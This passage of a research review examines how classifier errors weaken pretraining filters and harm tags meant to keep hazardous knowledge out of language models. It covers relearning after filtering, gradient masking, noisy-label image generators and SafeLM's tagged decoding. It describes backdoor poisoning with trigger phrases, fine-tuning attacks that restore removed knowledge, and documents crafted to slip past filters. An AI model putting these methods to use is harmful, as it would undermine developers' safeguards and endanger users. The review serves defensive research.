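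The explanation also implies that models trained on filtered text should be worse at telling filtered subjects apart, which Rathi and Radford confirmed. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of their smallest models to tell papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. The classifiers did much worse with models trained with token filtering than with the unfiltered model, although in both cases they could tell medical from non-medical text. A developer who filters out several subjects could therefore train the model to refuse all of them, but would struggle to make it treat one differently from another. Lee and colleagues instead teach refusal with marks in the text, which keeps the knowledge in the model.

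### Relearning medicine in three steps

Glarou and Jaggi pretrained a billion-parameter model on filtered text for about 20 billion tokens. It then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers from the PubMed database to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. This took two or three fine-tuning steps of about 41,000 tokens each. A model trained with token-level filtering needed about 230,000 tokens.

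The medical documents that the filter missed could have helped the attacker. If medical and other documents are about equally long, the filter's 1% miss rate left roughly 23 million tokens of medical text in the training data, over 200 times what the attacker needed. The test was also easy for the attacker to pass, because filtering had raised the loss on PubMed papers by only 0.21. When fine-tuning had closed a similar gap for a model with 521 million parameters, the model's loss on the answers to medical exam questions was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, up from 1.37 before fine-tuning. This difference between papers and exams may help explain why O'Brien and colleagues' biothreat filter, which was judged by exam questions, took longer to undo.

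Larger models also seem to relearn more efficiently. Marosi and Antal filtered text about the programming language Rust down to 3% of its normal share and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model that was equally good at other text. After they restored the Rust text, the filtered model closed half the gap. An unfiltered model trained from scratch had needed almost 50 times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. Their theory accounts for two trends in Rathi and Radford's results that seem to conflict. As models improve, a filtered model falls further behind on the missing subject but needs less data to learn it.

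Glarou and Jaggi's own method, DETER, uses some of the deleted documents to make relearning harder. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step in reverse to lower the probability it gives to medical text. At a billion parameters, this raised the number of tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss from 0.10 million to 2.09 million.

Glarou and Jaggi explain that the reverse steps give classifier errors more ways to do harm. The steps can counteract a missed document only if their effect spreads to text they didn't use. If a harmless document is wrongly flagged, the steps may train the model against its content. Glarou and Jaggi therefore used two thresholds. The filter removes the top-scoring 20% of the text, but the reverse steps use only the top 5%, where precision is 94% and recall is 51%.

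They did not vary the classifier's quality, so it is unknown how much false positives or missed branches of medicine weaken the method. The classifier also selected some of the test documents and may have missed the same kinds of medical text there, although the PubMed papers and exam questions came from elsewhere. Repeating Rathi and Radford's experiment with labels flipped in only one direction at a time would show which kind of error hurts DETER more.

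## Spanish stories left in an English corpus: how much a small leak teaches

Rathi and Radford's random flips produced both misses and false alarms, but in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Igor Shilov and colleagues varied only the misses. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target content, and left a chosen share of the Spanish stories unflagged. Spanish is harmless, but it makes a convenient target because a model can learn little of it from English text alone. The researchers also knew the right label for every story, since they had produced the Spanish text by machine translation.

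### The first stories do the most damage

The corpus contains every story in both languages. Spanish takes up 718 million of the 1.2 billion tokens because the tokenizer was built mainly for English and splits Spanish words into more pieces. The 64-million-parameter model trains on the corpus once. The filter deletes flagged stories without replacing them, so a perfect filter leaves 466 million tokens of English.

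A filter that misses 1% of the Spanish leaves about 7 million tokens of it, or 1.5% of the unflagged stream. One that misses 20% leaves 144 million, nearly a quarter of the stream. Shilov and colleagues measured each model's loss on unseen Spanish stories. The loss dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories stayed in training. The flipped medical labels and the chess experiment produced the same steep initial change. This makes sense for a language, because the first few stories already contain the most common words and constructions in the rest.

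Part of such a drop in loss could come merely from learning which tokens Spanish uses. A model that has never seen Spanish gives almost no probability to a token such as "¡", so a handful of stories would lower its loss just by including that token. The researchers therefore adjusted every model before measuring its loss, adding one number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and training these numbers on both languages. This gave even the perfectly filtered model a rough estimate of how common each token is. The leaked stories still lowered the loss steeply, so the model must also have learned from them how Spanish words fit together.

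An earlier experiment gives figures for filters that miss much more. It used only English stories, and the filters targeted those about forests and trees. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) reports that a filter that caught half of these stories raised the loss on them by about 0.3, and one that caught a quarter raised it by about 0.15. An increase of 0.3 means that the model assigns the right next token about three quarters of the probability it otherwise would. Even a filter that caught every one of these stories would probably raise the loss only modestly, because most of the words in a story about a forest also appear in other stories.

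### Measuring a leak in tokens

Shilov and colleagues compare filtering with their own method, selective gradient masking, which keeps flagged text in training but lets it change only a small reserved part of the model. The researchers delete that part after training. A Spanish story that the classifier misses can change any weight, but the reserved part already handles Spanish, so most of what the model learns from the story also ends up there and is deleted.

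To compare the methods, they define a measure called leakage. They first train ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which gives a curve from the number of Spanish tokens to the loss on Spanish. For any other model, they can then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

leakage = Spanish tokens needed for the same loss in ordinary training / Spanish tokens missed

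Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. A filtered model is an ordinary model trained on English and the missed Spanish, so it learns as much from each missed token as any ordinary model would. With gradient masking, the model learned only as much from 144 million missed tokens as an ordinary model would from about 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% for miss rates up to 40%.

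The 965,000 tokens are about 0.13% of the Spanish text, so a filter would need a recall of 99.87% to keep the model's Spanish as poor as masking did with a recall of 80%. This comparison may overstate masking's advantage somewhat, because the leakage figures use losses that aren't adjusted for token frequencies, and deleting part of a model can make it assign extremely low probabilities to some tokens. With the adjustment, masking still removed more Spanish than filtering at every miss rate above zero. A missed document can therefore do less damage under masking than under filtering, where it always has its full effect.

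Masking leaves a model worse at English than filtering does. With 1% of the Spanish missed, the masked model was about as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training.

Shilov and colleagues then added false positives. They varied both the recall and the share of English stories wrongly flagged as Spanish, and recorded the difference in loss between masking and filtering for each combination. The filter removed as much Spanish as masking only at perfect recall, and it did especially badly when recall was between 40% and 80%. Masking usually did worse than filtering on English, but the gap shrank as the classifier got worse.

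The grid shows only differences between the two methods, so we can't use it to measure how much the false positives weaken the filtered model's English. But the model trains on each text only once, so deleting a tenth of the English shortens its English training by a tenth. Masking helps little here, because a wrongly flagged story mainly trains the part of the model that the researchers later delete.

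### Biology in articles about medicine

The only errors in the Spanish labels were ones the researchers introduced. To test natural errors, they trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier scores each article on 64 topics, and the researchers assigned each article to its highest-scoring topic. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens.

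An article about a drug may explain a lot of cell biology and still be filed under medicine. A narrow filter, which removes only articles filed under biology, leaves that explanation in the corpus. A broad filter also removes articles filed under medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. It misses less biology but deletes many articles that contain none.

The table shows the percentage of its training that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss as each of the other models. Values above 100% mean that the filtered model reached a lower loss than the unfiltered one, because it spent the same number of training steps on fewer subjects.

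| | **Narrow filter** | **Broad filter** | **Gradient masking** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| **Medicine, chemistry, environment** | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| **General knowledge** | 110% | 115% | 95% |

The broad filter removed only slightly more biology than the narrow one but badly damaged the neighboring subjects. The difference in the relearning test was also small. The broadly filtered model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered one, and the narrowly filtered model needed 85 million. By these measures, the model learned little from the biology scattered through other articles, and removing it wasn't worth the damage. The researchers found much the same trade-offs when they repeated the training runs with military topics as the target.

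This seems to conflict with the Spanish result, where a small leak had a large effect. One reason may be that biology articles are in ordinary English, so a model trained on history and geography can already predict much of their text. It then has less to learn from the leaked biology, at least as measured by average loss. A few leaked facts could matter to a user without changing that average much. Shilov and colleagues warn that loss is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and that their models were too small to be tested with exams on dangerous knowledge.

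As with the toxicity scorers, the test may miss some of the classifier's errors, because the same topic labels selected both the articles to delete and the biology articles for the test.

The masked model had the highest loss on biology even though it trained on all the medical articles. But it took 92 million tokens to relearn biology, no more than the broadly filtered model. At the start of relearning, the masked model's loss on biology also fell faster than that of a narrowly filtered model that was about equally good at general text, so masking probably suppressed some of the knowledge more than it removed it.

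### The same miss rate in a larger model

Larger models usually train on more text. A common rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, is about 20 tokens for each parameter. Suppose that 1% of a corpus is target content and a filter misses 1% of that. A model with 600 million parameters then sees about 1.2 million tokens of missed text, and one with 13 billion sees about 26 million, although the missed text makes up the same share of both corpora. If its effect depends on that share, the larger model is no worse off, but if it depends on the number of tokens, the filter has to improve as models grow.

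Research on poisoning suggests that the amount of unwanted text can matter more than its share of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on web text containing planted documents. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger but behaved normally without it.

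The attack failed with 100 planted documents and worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers repeated the test with a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German, using a 6.9-billion-parameter model partway through its pretraining. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and much less on how much clean text separated them.

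Shilov and colleagues conclude from this work that larger models need more accurate classifiers. If missed documents acted like poisoned documents, a filter would have to keep the missed text in the example under 420,000 tokens. It could then miss at most 0.35% of the target content for the smallest model and only 0.016% for the largest.

There are good reasons to doubt that documents missed by a filter affect a model the way poisoned documents do. All 250 planted documents train the model to write nonsense after a certain phrase. The phrase is rare, so the clean text has no examples to the contrary, and writing random tokens requires no knowledge. Switching to German requires more, but the model had presumably learned some German already. By contrast, 250 documents that a biology filter misses might describe 250 different procedures once each.

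Systematic errors weaken this objection. If a classifier misses a whole subtopic, the missed documents will repeat many of the same facts, and unusual words they share may prompt the model to recall those facts, much as a trigger would. Someone who knew how a filter worked could also write such documents on purpose.

### How often a model must see a fact

For scattered knowledge, the more relevant figure is the number of exposures a model needs before it can recall a fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million parameters, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and leveled off at around 1,000.

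*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) suggests that there may be no clear point at which a model has learned a fact, so it treats recall as improving with each encounter. Studies of real training text are consistent with this. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, starting early in pretraining. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes an experiment in which removing the documents related to a fact made a model worse at answering questions about it.

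The curve for invented facts is roughly logarithmic, which is bad news for a filter with moderately high recall. As an illustration, suppose that accuracy rises exactly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, from no gain at one exposure to the full gain at 1,000. For a fact that appears 1,000 times in the unfiltered corpus, the filter would then have these effects:

| **Recall** | **Exposures left** | **Share of the gain left** |
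|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 95% | 50 | 57% |
| 99% | 10 | 33% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0% |

A rare fact is easier to remove. If it appears 40 times, a filter with 95% recall leaves two exposures and about a tenth of the full gain. But in a corpus 20 times as large with the same composition, the fact appears 800 times and the same filter leaves 40 exposures, as many as the smaller corpus contained without a filter.

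But a larger corpus also gives the model more other text to learn between exposures, which gives it more chance to forget. Research on test contamination, where benchmark questions appear in the training data, gives some idea of how much this helps. *How much can we forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) concludes that individual examples can matter under Chinchilla scaling, but quite likely don't in the much longer training runs of many recent models. In its experiments on models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, even questions repeated 144 times could lose their effect after enough further training.

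Documents that a filter misses are harder for a model to forget than a contaminated test, because they keep appearing during training, up to the last day if the classifier makes the same errors throughout the corpus. Even a single copy of a document may have a large effect if it contains the exact text that a user later asks for. Scaling curves in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) suggest that one copy of a test in the training data lowers the loss on that test further than any amount of training on the clean corpus could.

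### Filters that seem to improve with scale

Rathi and Radford's medical filter became more effective as their models grew, even though its labels were imperfect. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, over a wider range of sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They kept the hazardous text at 1% of the size of the general text and filtered out virology. The larger the filtered model, the further it fell behind an unfiltered model of the same size, and the less it recovered after further training on virology.

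These results are compatible with the concern about larger corpora, because Roland and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, measure each filtered model against an unfiltered one. As models grow, the unfiltered one improves faster on virology, so the gap widens. But the researchers note that larger filtered models are still better at virology in absolute terms than smaller ones. For knowledge absence, the absolute level matters more, because an attacker can use what the model explains even if an unfiltered model would have explained it better.

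The runs at different sizes also used accurate labels, so they show how filtering scales when almost nothing is missed. In a separate test, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data, and the filter treated the unlabeled text as harmless. Filtering then removed much less knowledge than their method, which uses removable modules that can absorb some of the unlabeled text.

The formula from the chess experiments suggests that misses eventually limit the gap as well. With a 1% miss rate, the filter can reduce the odds of a correct answer by a factor of at most 100, however large the model. Larger models also memorize text faster, so each missed document has more effect.

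A fixed miss rate probably becomes more dangerous in absolute terms as models and corpora grow together. How fast the danger grows is unclear, because none of these experiments held the miss rate fixed while measuring what models of different sizes could recall about the target.

### Spanish under a tag

If the Spanish stories were tagged instead of filtered out, the model would train on all 718 million tokens of Spanish. With a recall of 99%, 711 million of them would carry the bad token and 7 million the good one. With a recall of 80%, the split would be 574 million and 144 million. The model would learn Spanish in both cases, so the miss rate hardly matters if the goal is to keep it from knowing the language.

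The miss rate does affect how often the model writes Spanish unprompted. At a recall of 99%, about one in 100 stories with the good token would be in Spanish, so a model that learned perfectly would begin a Spanish story about that often. At 80%, it would do so one time in six. But every training story that has the good token and opens with "Había una niña" continues in Spanish, whether the classifier missed 1% of the Spanish stories or 20%. If a user starts a story that way, the tagged model would probably continue in fluent Spanish, while a filtered model at a 1% miss rate would have trained on only 7 million tokens of Spanish. Even perfect recall might not stop the tagged model from continuing in Spanish, as the email addresses in Korbak and colleagues' experiment suggest.

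The poisoning experiments suggest that a model can learn a tag easily. A trigger phrase works much like a bad token, because both indicate what kind of text comes next. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to teach a model with 13 billion parameters to associate a trigger phrase with the text that follows it, and in the language-switching test, similar-looking phrases did not make the model switch languages. Even a classifier with poor recall would put the bad token on far more than 250 documents in most corpora. The model would then learn what the bad token means, though the documents the classifier missed would still carry the good token.

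Such a link can also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the German trigger gradually became less reliable. If tags behave the same way, a developer who leaves them out of later training stages could lose some of the control they provide, even if the labels were accurate.

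## Image generators trained on wrong labels

A language model trained on tagged text learns which text tends to follow each tag. Many image generators similarly learn which images go with each label, so that a user can ask for a cat or a truck. Researchers can easily vary the label errors by taking a dataset with reliable labels and changing a chosen share of them before training a generator. Most use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten equally large classes, or CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 600 photographs each.

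### A mixture of the true classes

Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. If some labels are wrong, the best possible generator learns the distribution of images given the recorded label. For example, if some photographs labeled "cat" show dogs, it will sometimes generate a dog when asked for a cat.

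Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, write this distribution as a sum over the true labels:

p(image | recorded label) = Σ p(true label | recorded label) × p(image | true label)

The formula describes the training data, so it applies equally to text. With the numbers from the calculated example of a million documents, the two tags give

p(text | good) = 0.9995 × p(text | harmless) + 0.0005 × p(text | target)

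p(text | bad) = 0.32 × p(text | target) + 0.68 × p(text | harmless)

A model that learned perfectly would therefore write harmless text about two thirds of the time after the bad token. The weights are the shares of each kind of text in the two streams, not the classifier's error rates.

The formula assumes errors are random within each true class. If they aren't, p(image | true label, recorded label) replaces p(image | true label). The weights stay the same, but the target part of good mode then consists only of the kind of text the classifier misses. A model trained with a toxicity scorer that catches every swear word would write polite-sounding insults in good mode, but no obscene ones.

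### Good images of the wrong class

Thekumparampil and colleagues' results for handwritten digits are close to what the formula predicts. When 20% of the labels were wrong, 77% of the digits a standard GAN generated matched the requested label, and when half were wrong, 48% matched.

Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, behave similarly. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained them on CIFAR images and used a separate classifier to check whether the generated images matched the requested label. With half the labels wrong, the share that matched fell from 94% to 41% on CIFAR-10 and from 65% to 17% on CIFAR-100. They trained the models for longer as they added wrong labels, so every model saw the same number of correct labels. The drop therefore came from the wrong labels, not from a shortage of correct ones.

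The mixture alone would give about 47% and 33%, so these models did worse than a perfect learner. The shortfall is much larger on CIFAR-100, possibly because it has only a tenth as many images per label.

Wrong labels hardly changed image quality in Peng and Jin's CIFAR-10 experiment. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of quality for which lower is better, rose from 3.49 with correct labels to 3.62 with half of them wrong. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images without using their labels.

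The next table compares this measure with a version calculated for each class separately and then averaged, which also rises when images are of the wrong class. All the models are standard diffusion models trained with random label errors. Na and colleagues tested up to 40% wrong labels, and Chen, Dobbie and colleagues extended the series to 80% in *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025).

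| **Wrong labels** | **CIFAR-10, all images** | **CIFAR-10, by class** | **CIFAR-100, all images** | **CIFAR-100, by class** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9 | 10.2 | 2.5 | 67.0 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 16.2 | 3.0 | 79.9 |
| 40% | 2.1 | 30.5 | 3.4 | 100.0 |
| 60% | 3.7 | 51.7 | 7.1 | 117.8 |
| 80% | 5.8 | 79.4 | 11.1 | 147.0 |

On CIFAR-10, getting 40% of the labels wrong tripled the distance by class but barely changed the distance for all images. Overall quality became noticeably worse only when at least 60% of the labels were wrong. *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise* (Kurucu, Englesson and Azizpour, 2026) found the same weakness in a newer kind of generator. Random errors in 40% of the labels raised the overall distance from 2.67 to 3.19 and lowered a score for how well the images fit their labels from 0.94 to 0.55.

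Image quality holds up when labels are wrong because every training image is still a real photograph. Wrong labels change how the images are sorted but not which images the model is trained on. The same should be true of a tagged language model. Its fluency and general knowledge could look normal even if its tags were badly wrong, so a developer would have to compare its output after each tag token to find the errors.

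The damage also grows steadily with the number of wrong labels. In *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kaneko, Ushiku and Harada (2018) trained classifiers on the output of standard conditional GANs and tested them on real images. Accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the share of random label errors rose, with a correlation of −0.99. In the filtering experiments, by contrast, the model learned the most from the first few missed documents. Those experiments measured how well a model predicts the target content, whereas a generator's label accuracy depends on how often it produces the wrong class, and that frequency rises in proportion to the label errors.

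### Confusing cats with dogs

Real labelers are more likely to confuse a cat with a dog than with a truck. To imitate this, researchers change labels only to those of similar classes. In Na and colleagues' experiments, changing 40% of labels this way raised the distance by class to 15.2 on CIFAR-10 and 89.1 on CIFAR-100, a smaller increase than random errors caused at the same rate.

The CIFAR-10 result partly reflects how researchers define the error rate. In the scheme that Kaneko and colleagues describe, some cats and dogs swap labels, and some trucks are labeled as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses. The other five classes keep their labels, so a rate of 40% changes only 20% of all labels. On CIFAR-100, every class is affected, and the damage is smaller probably because the confused classes resemble each other.

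An average over classes can hide a severe failure in one of them. At a label-noise rate of 70%, one of Kaneko and colleagues' standard GANs, when given the label "cat", produced a dog 56% of the time and a cat only 36% of the time. A tagging classifier that mislabels most of one subtopic would cause the same problem, and the average rate of unwanted output might barely change.

### Training through a noise matrix

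If a developer knows how often each true label becomes each recorded one, training can take the errors into account. These probabilities form a noise matrix. For the classifier in the calculated example, it is:

| | **Recorded as good** | **Recorded as bad** |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless text** | 98% | 2% |
| **Target text** | 5% | 95% |

Thekumparampil et al. and Kaneko et al. use the matrix in a similar way. When the generator draws an image for the label "cat", they randomly change the label using the probabilities in the matrix, then pass both to the discriminator. The discriminator compares these pairs with real images and their recorded labels. If the generator copied the errors in the data, its pairs would contain those errors twice, so it can match the real pairs only by drawing cats for "cat".

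Both papers prove that this recovers the true classes in the ideal case if the matrix has an inverse. With two tags, it does unless the classifier flags target text and harmless text at the same rate. In the digits experiment with half the labels wrong, the correction raised the share of matching images from 48% to 99%.

Diffusion models have no discriminator, so Na and colleagues correct the training objective instead. For each image, they estimate the probability of every possible true label, given the recorded label and the image itself. They then train the average of the model's predictions for those labels, weighted by these probabilities. The same idea could apply to a language model with a harmless mode and a target mode. Each document with the good token would train both modes, in proportion to how likely it was to be harmless or target content. If the classifier missed a document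 with obvious signs of target content, that document would mostly train the target mode despite its good token.

Other methods don't need a matrix. Chen and colleagues start by discarding the recorded labels, then let the model gradually predict new ones. They rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn correct labels before memorizing wrong ones. The table compares the distance by class at a 40% error rate. Na and colleagues' correction used the true matrix.

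| | **No correction** | **Noise matrix** | **Predicted labels** | **No label errors** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, random errors** | 30.5 | 15.9 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| **CIFAR-10, similar classes** | 15.2 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| **CIFAR-100, random errors** | 100.0 | 93.2 | 76.6 | 67.0 |
| **CIFAR-100, similar classes** | 89.1 | 73.1 | 89.3 | 67.0 |

Predicted labels worked better on random errors, but they didn't help when similar classes were confused on CIFAR-100. A model can learn a consistent error as if it were a real pattern. Peng and Jin saw this in ordinary image classifiers on CIFAR-10. With half the labels wrong, accuracy was 85% when the errors were random and 41% when every wrong label was the next class in the list.

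### When the correction fails

The matrix method works poorly when label noise is high. Thekumparampil and colleagues prove that the remaining error is at most a multiple of the mismatch detectable during training. For ten classes with random errors, that multiple is about 2.4 when 40% of labels are wrong and about 15 when 80% are. Chen and colleagues tested Na and colleagues' method and found almost no benefit on CIFAR-10 with 80% wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, its training often collapsed at high noise.

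For the two tags in the calculated example, the multiple is only 1.1. But the bound covers the whole distribution, and target text is only 1% of that, so a model could get all the target text wrong and still have a small total error.

The developer also has to estimate the matrix. Kaneko and colleagues' estimates worked well on CIFAR-10 at most noise levels, but with 70% random errors on CIFAR-100, the generated images matched their labels no more often than chance. In a pretraining corpus, the matrix is hard to estimate because missed documents are rare. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged documents from the example would contain about five target documents, too few to estimate the miss rate precisely.

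Even an exact matrix fails if the errors depend on the individual item, because it gives only one error rate for each class. For the classifier that misses one whole subtopic out of 20, the matrix gives every target document a 5% chance of being missed. The true chance is 100% for documents on that subtopic and zero for the others. No document on the missed subtopic has the bad token, so the labels don't link that subtopic to the target.

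Tests on real errors show a smaller benefit. Clothing1M contains a million pictures from shopping websites, about 62% of them correctly labeled. Kaneko and colleagues estimated the matrix from 25,000 pictures that also had checked labels. Classifiers trained on the generated images were 49.5% accurate on real pictures without the correction and 51.7% with it, but using a generator trained on 50,000 correctly labeled pictures gave 56.6%. Adding the noisy million to that generator's training data, with the correction, gave 57.0%. A developer with a small, carefully labeled set of documents might therefore get better results by also training on it than by using it only to estimate errors.

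Kurucu and colleagues' method gave a larger improvement on real errors. At two points in training, it gives less weight to any image that another label would explain better than the recorded one. On 50 classes of pictures with labels from the web, the score for how well images fit their labels rose from 0.35 to 0.54. The method also helped with errors that depended on the item, but this was tested only on points arranged in spirals. Giving doubtful items less weight resembles filtering, and on CIFAR-10 the version that improved the labels most also made overall image quality somewhat worse.

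The studies of the noise matrix tested it on images and simple synthetic data. Neither Korbak and colleagues nor Prabhumoye and colleagues used such a matrix when they trained language models on tagged text, so none of these studies tested its value for tagged pretraining text.

### From image labels to text tags

The classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so with a 5% rate of random errors, 5% of the images under every label are wrong. When target content is rare, the share of errors is much lower than that after the good token, but after the bad token it is about as high as under a label in the experiments with 60% or 80% errors. The bad token is still very informative, because target content in the calculated example is about 630 times as common after it as after the good token. With a similar share of random errors in ten balanced classes, cats would be only about four times as common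 under "cat" as under any other label. The image results therefore probably exaggerate how much false positives weaken a bad tag.

The experiments also change labels in both directions at once. In the later tests with hazard marks, as whenever a developer moves a threshold, one type of error decreases and the other increases.

A larger difference is that the label is the only information the image generators in these experiments get about the desired content. A language model also has the prompt, which can reveal the topic and outweigh the good token. Peng and Jin suggest that models withstand errors better when they have more information. To test this idea, they trained one model to translate sentences and another to summarize news articles, which give the model much more information. When they replaced half of the reference translations and summaries with poor ones from a barely trained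 model, the loss rose by 32% for translation and 18% for summarization. But they corrupted the text that the model had to write, not a tag describing it. A rich context may make a wrong tag less harmful, but it may also make a correct tag less useful, because the model can predict much of the text without it.

In image generation, the partly formed image acts somewhat like a prompt. Na and colleagues show that the recorded label matters most while the image is still nearly pure noise. Once a recognizable subject, such as a cat, has emerged, the image itself largely determines the true class, and a wrong label has little influence on the remaining steps. Text written from a neutral opening is like an image at the start of this process. A prompt full of target content is more like a half-finished image, so the measured effects of wrong labels are a poor guide to that case.

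## Harm tags in web text: the SafeLM models

The image generators receive a label and produce an image to match it. Maini and colleagues trained language models, called SafeLM, that also predict the label. The models have 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 600 billion tokens, from which they learned where a harm tag is likely to appear. When a model generates text, a decoding method (a procedure for choosing the next words) avoids continuations that would probably lead to the tag.

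### Labels from two classifiers

The harm scores cover a broader range of content than the biothreat filter. Each text gets a score from 0 to 5. A text can score 1 for the word "damn" or a mention of alcohol, 3 for prejudiced remarks or moderate violence, and 5 for hate speech, threats or instructions for crimes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored a sample of web text, and its scores are used as the reference.

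Maini and colleagues scored the whole corpus with two cheaper classifiers. One is Qwen 2.5-7B, an open-weight language model that follows the same written instructions, and the other is a fine-tuned text classifier with 137 million parameters. They took the higher of the two scores to raise recall. In the table, any score above 0 counts as unsafe, and the results are based on about 3,000 texts that they held back for testing.

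| | **Missed, of 453 unsafe texts** | **Wrongly flagged, of 2,548 safe texts** | **Precision** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small classifier** | 102 (23%) | 191 (7.5%) | 65% |
| **Qwen 2.5-7B** | 48 (11%) | 621 (24%) | 39% |
| **Higher of the two scores** | 22 (5%) | 671 (26%) | 39% |

Adding the small classifier to Qwen caught 26 more unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 50 more safe ones, which is worthwhile for a developer who wants high recall. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, together they would have missed only about 11 unsafe texts. They missed more than that, so they tend to miss some of the same texts.

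Some models the researchers tried and rejected made stranger mistakes. A Llama model gave a score of 4 to an article about a student's motorized sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. A smaller Qwen model flagged a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten for "illegal activity".

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger classifier that the SafeLM team released. The classifier missed 30% of harmful answers written by a language model and flagged 12.5% of harmless ones. These answers differ from web pages but are closer to the text a harm detector checks when a model is in use.

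### A tag that the model has to predict

The tagging procedure goes through a flagged text word by word and inserts the tag before each word with a probability of 5%. A passage of 200 words therefore gets about ten tags, and unflagged text gets none. The tags are ordinary tokens in the training data, so the model learns to predict them along with everything else. For a model that learned perfectly,

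p(tag comes next | text so far) = 0.05 × p(classifier flagged this text | text so far)

The tag probability can thus be used to detect harm, but the model has learned only what the classifier flags. Maini and colleagues tag text "identified as unsafe" without giving a cutoff score. If they tag any text that scores above 0, and the classifier's errors are random, the tag probability would be about 4.8% for a clearly unsafe text and about 1.3% for a clearly safe one, compared with 5% and zero if the labels were perfect.

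As a side effect, random placement makes the absence of tags informative too. Only 0.6% of flagged passages would run for 100 words without a tag, so each untagged word should lower the model's odds that the text was flagged by 5%. Suppose the content alone puts those odds at 99 to 1. The chance that the text was flagged then falls to 82% after 60 untagged words and to 37% after 100.

Users don't put tags in their prompts, and the decoding method steers away from tags in the answer, so the warning could fade as a harmful answer gets longer. A real model probably doesn't keep track this exactly. Later training also included some tagged harmful answers, which should teach the model that tagged text may still follow an untagged prompt.

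### How decoding turns errors into behavior

The decoding method, Safe Beam Search (SafeBeam), keeps several partial answers at once and extends each with many possible next tokens. For every extension, it checks the probability the model assigns to a harm tag coming right after it. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, keeps the most likely of the remaining extensions, and repeats.

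Because SafeBeam always discards half the candidates, only the ranking of the tag probabilities matters. Random errors bring the probabilities for safe and unsafe text closer together without changing their order, but systematic errors can reverse it.

Suppose someone asks how investment fraud works, and the model could either explain the tricks swindlers use or drift into a persuasive pitch for a fraudulent scheme. If the classifier wrongly flags 40% of pages that explain such tricks but catches only 10% of fraudulent pitches, the tag probabilities are 2% for the explanation and 0.5% for the pitch. SafeBeam would then tend to discard the harmless explanation because of the false positives, and keep the harmful pitch because the classifier missed most pages like it.

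False positives therefore do more direct harm here than with the good and bad tokens placed before sentences, where they mainly mix harmless text into what the model learns to write after the bad token, a mode that nobody uses. SafeBeam uses the detector at every step, even when the question is harmless. It can choose a refusal only if one is among the candidates, and it keeps half of the candidates even when all of them are harmful.

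### Separating the tag from the other data

Tags are one part of SafeLM. The researchers also had a Llama model rewrite texts with scores of 1 to 3, for example as a conversation in which a parent explains a lynching to a child. They turned texts with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into articles on ethics.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models complied with. The last row gives the results after further training on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but tend to weaken earlier safety training.

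| | **Ordinary pretraining** | **Safety pretraining** | **Safety pretraining with SafeBeam** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After pretraining** | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| **After instruction and safety training** | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| **After training on mathematics** | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The result that Maini and colleagues report in their abstract, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, comes from the last row, with a slight difference in rounding. They also added the types of data one at a time and measured each model after the training on mathematics:

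- Keeping only texts with a score of 0 raised the rate from 38.8% to 43.8%.
- Adding the rewritten texts lowered it to 33.6%.
- Adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%.
- Adding the ethics articles lowered it to 23.0%, according to the chart, or 20.0%, according to the text.

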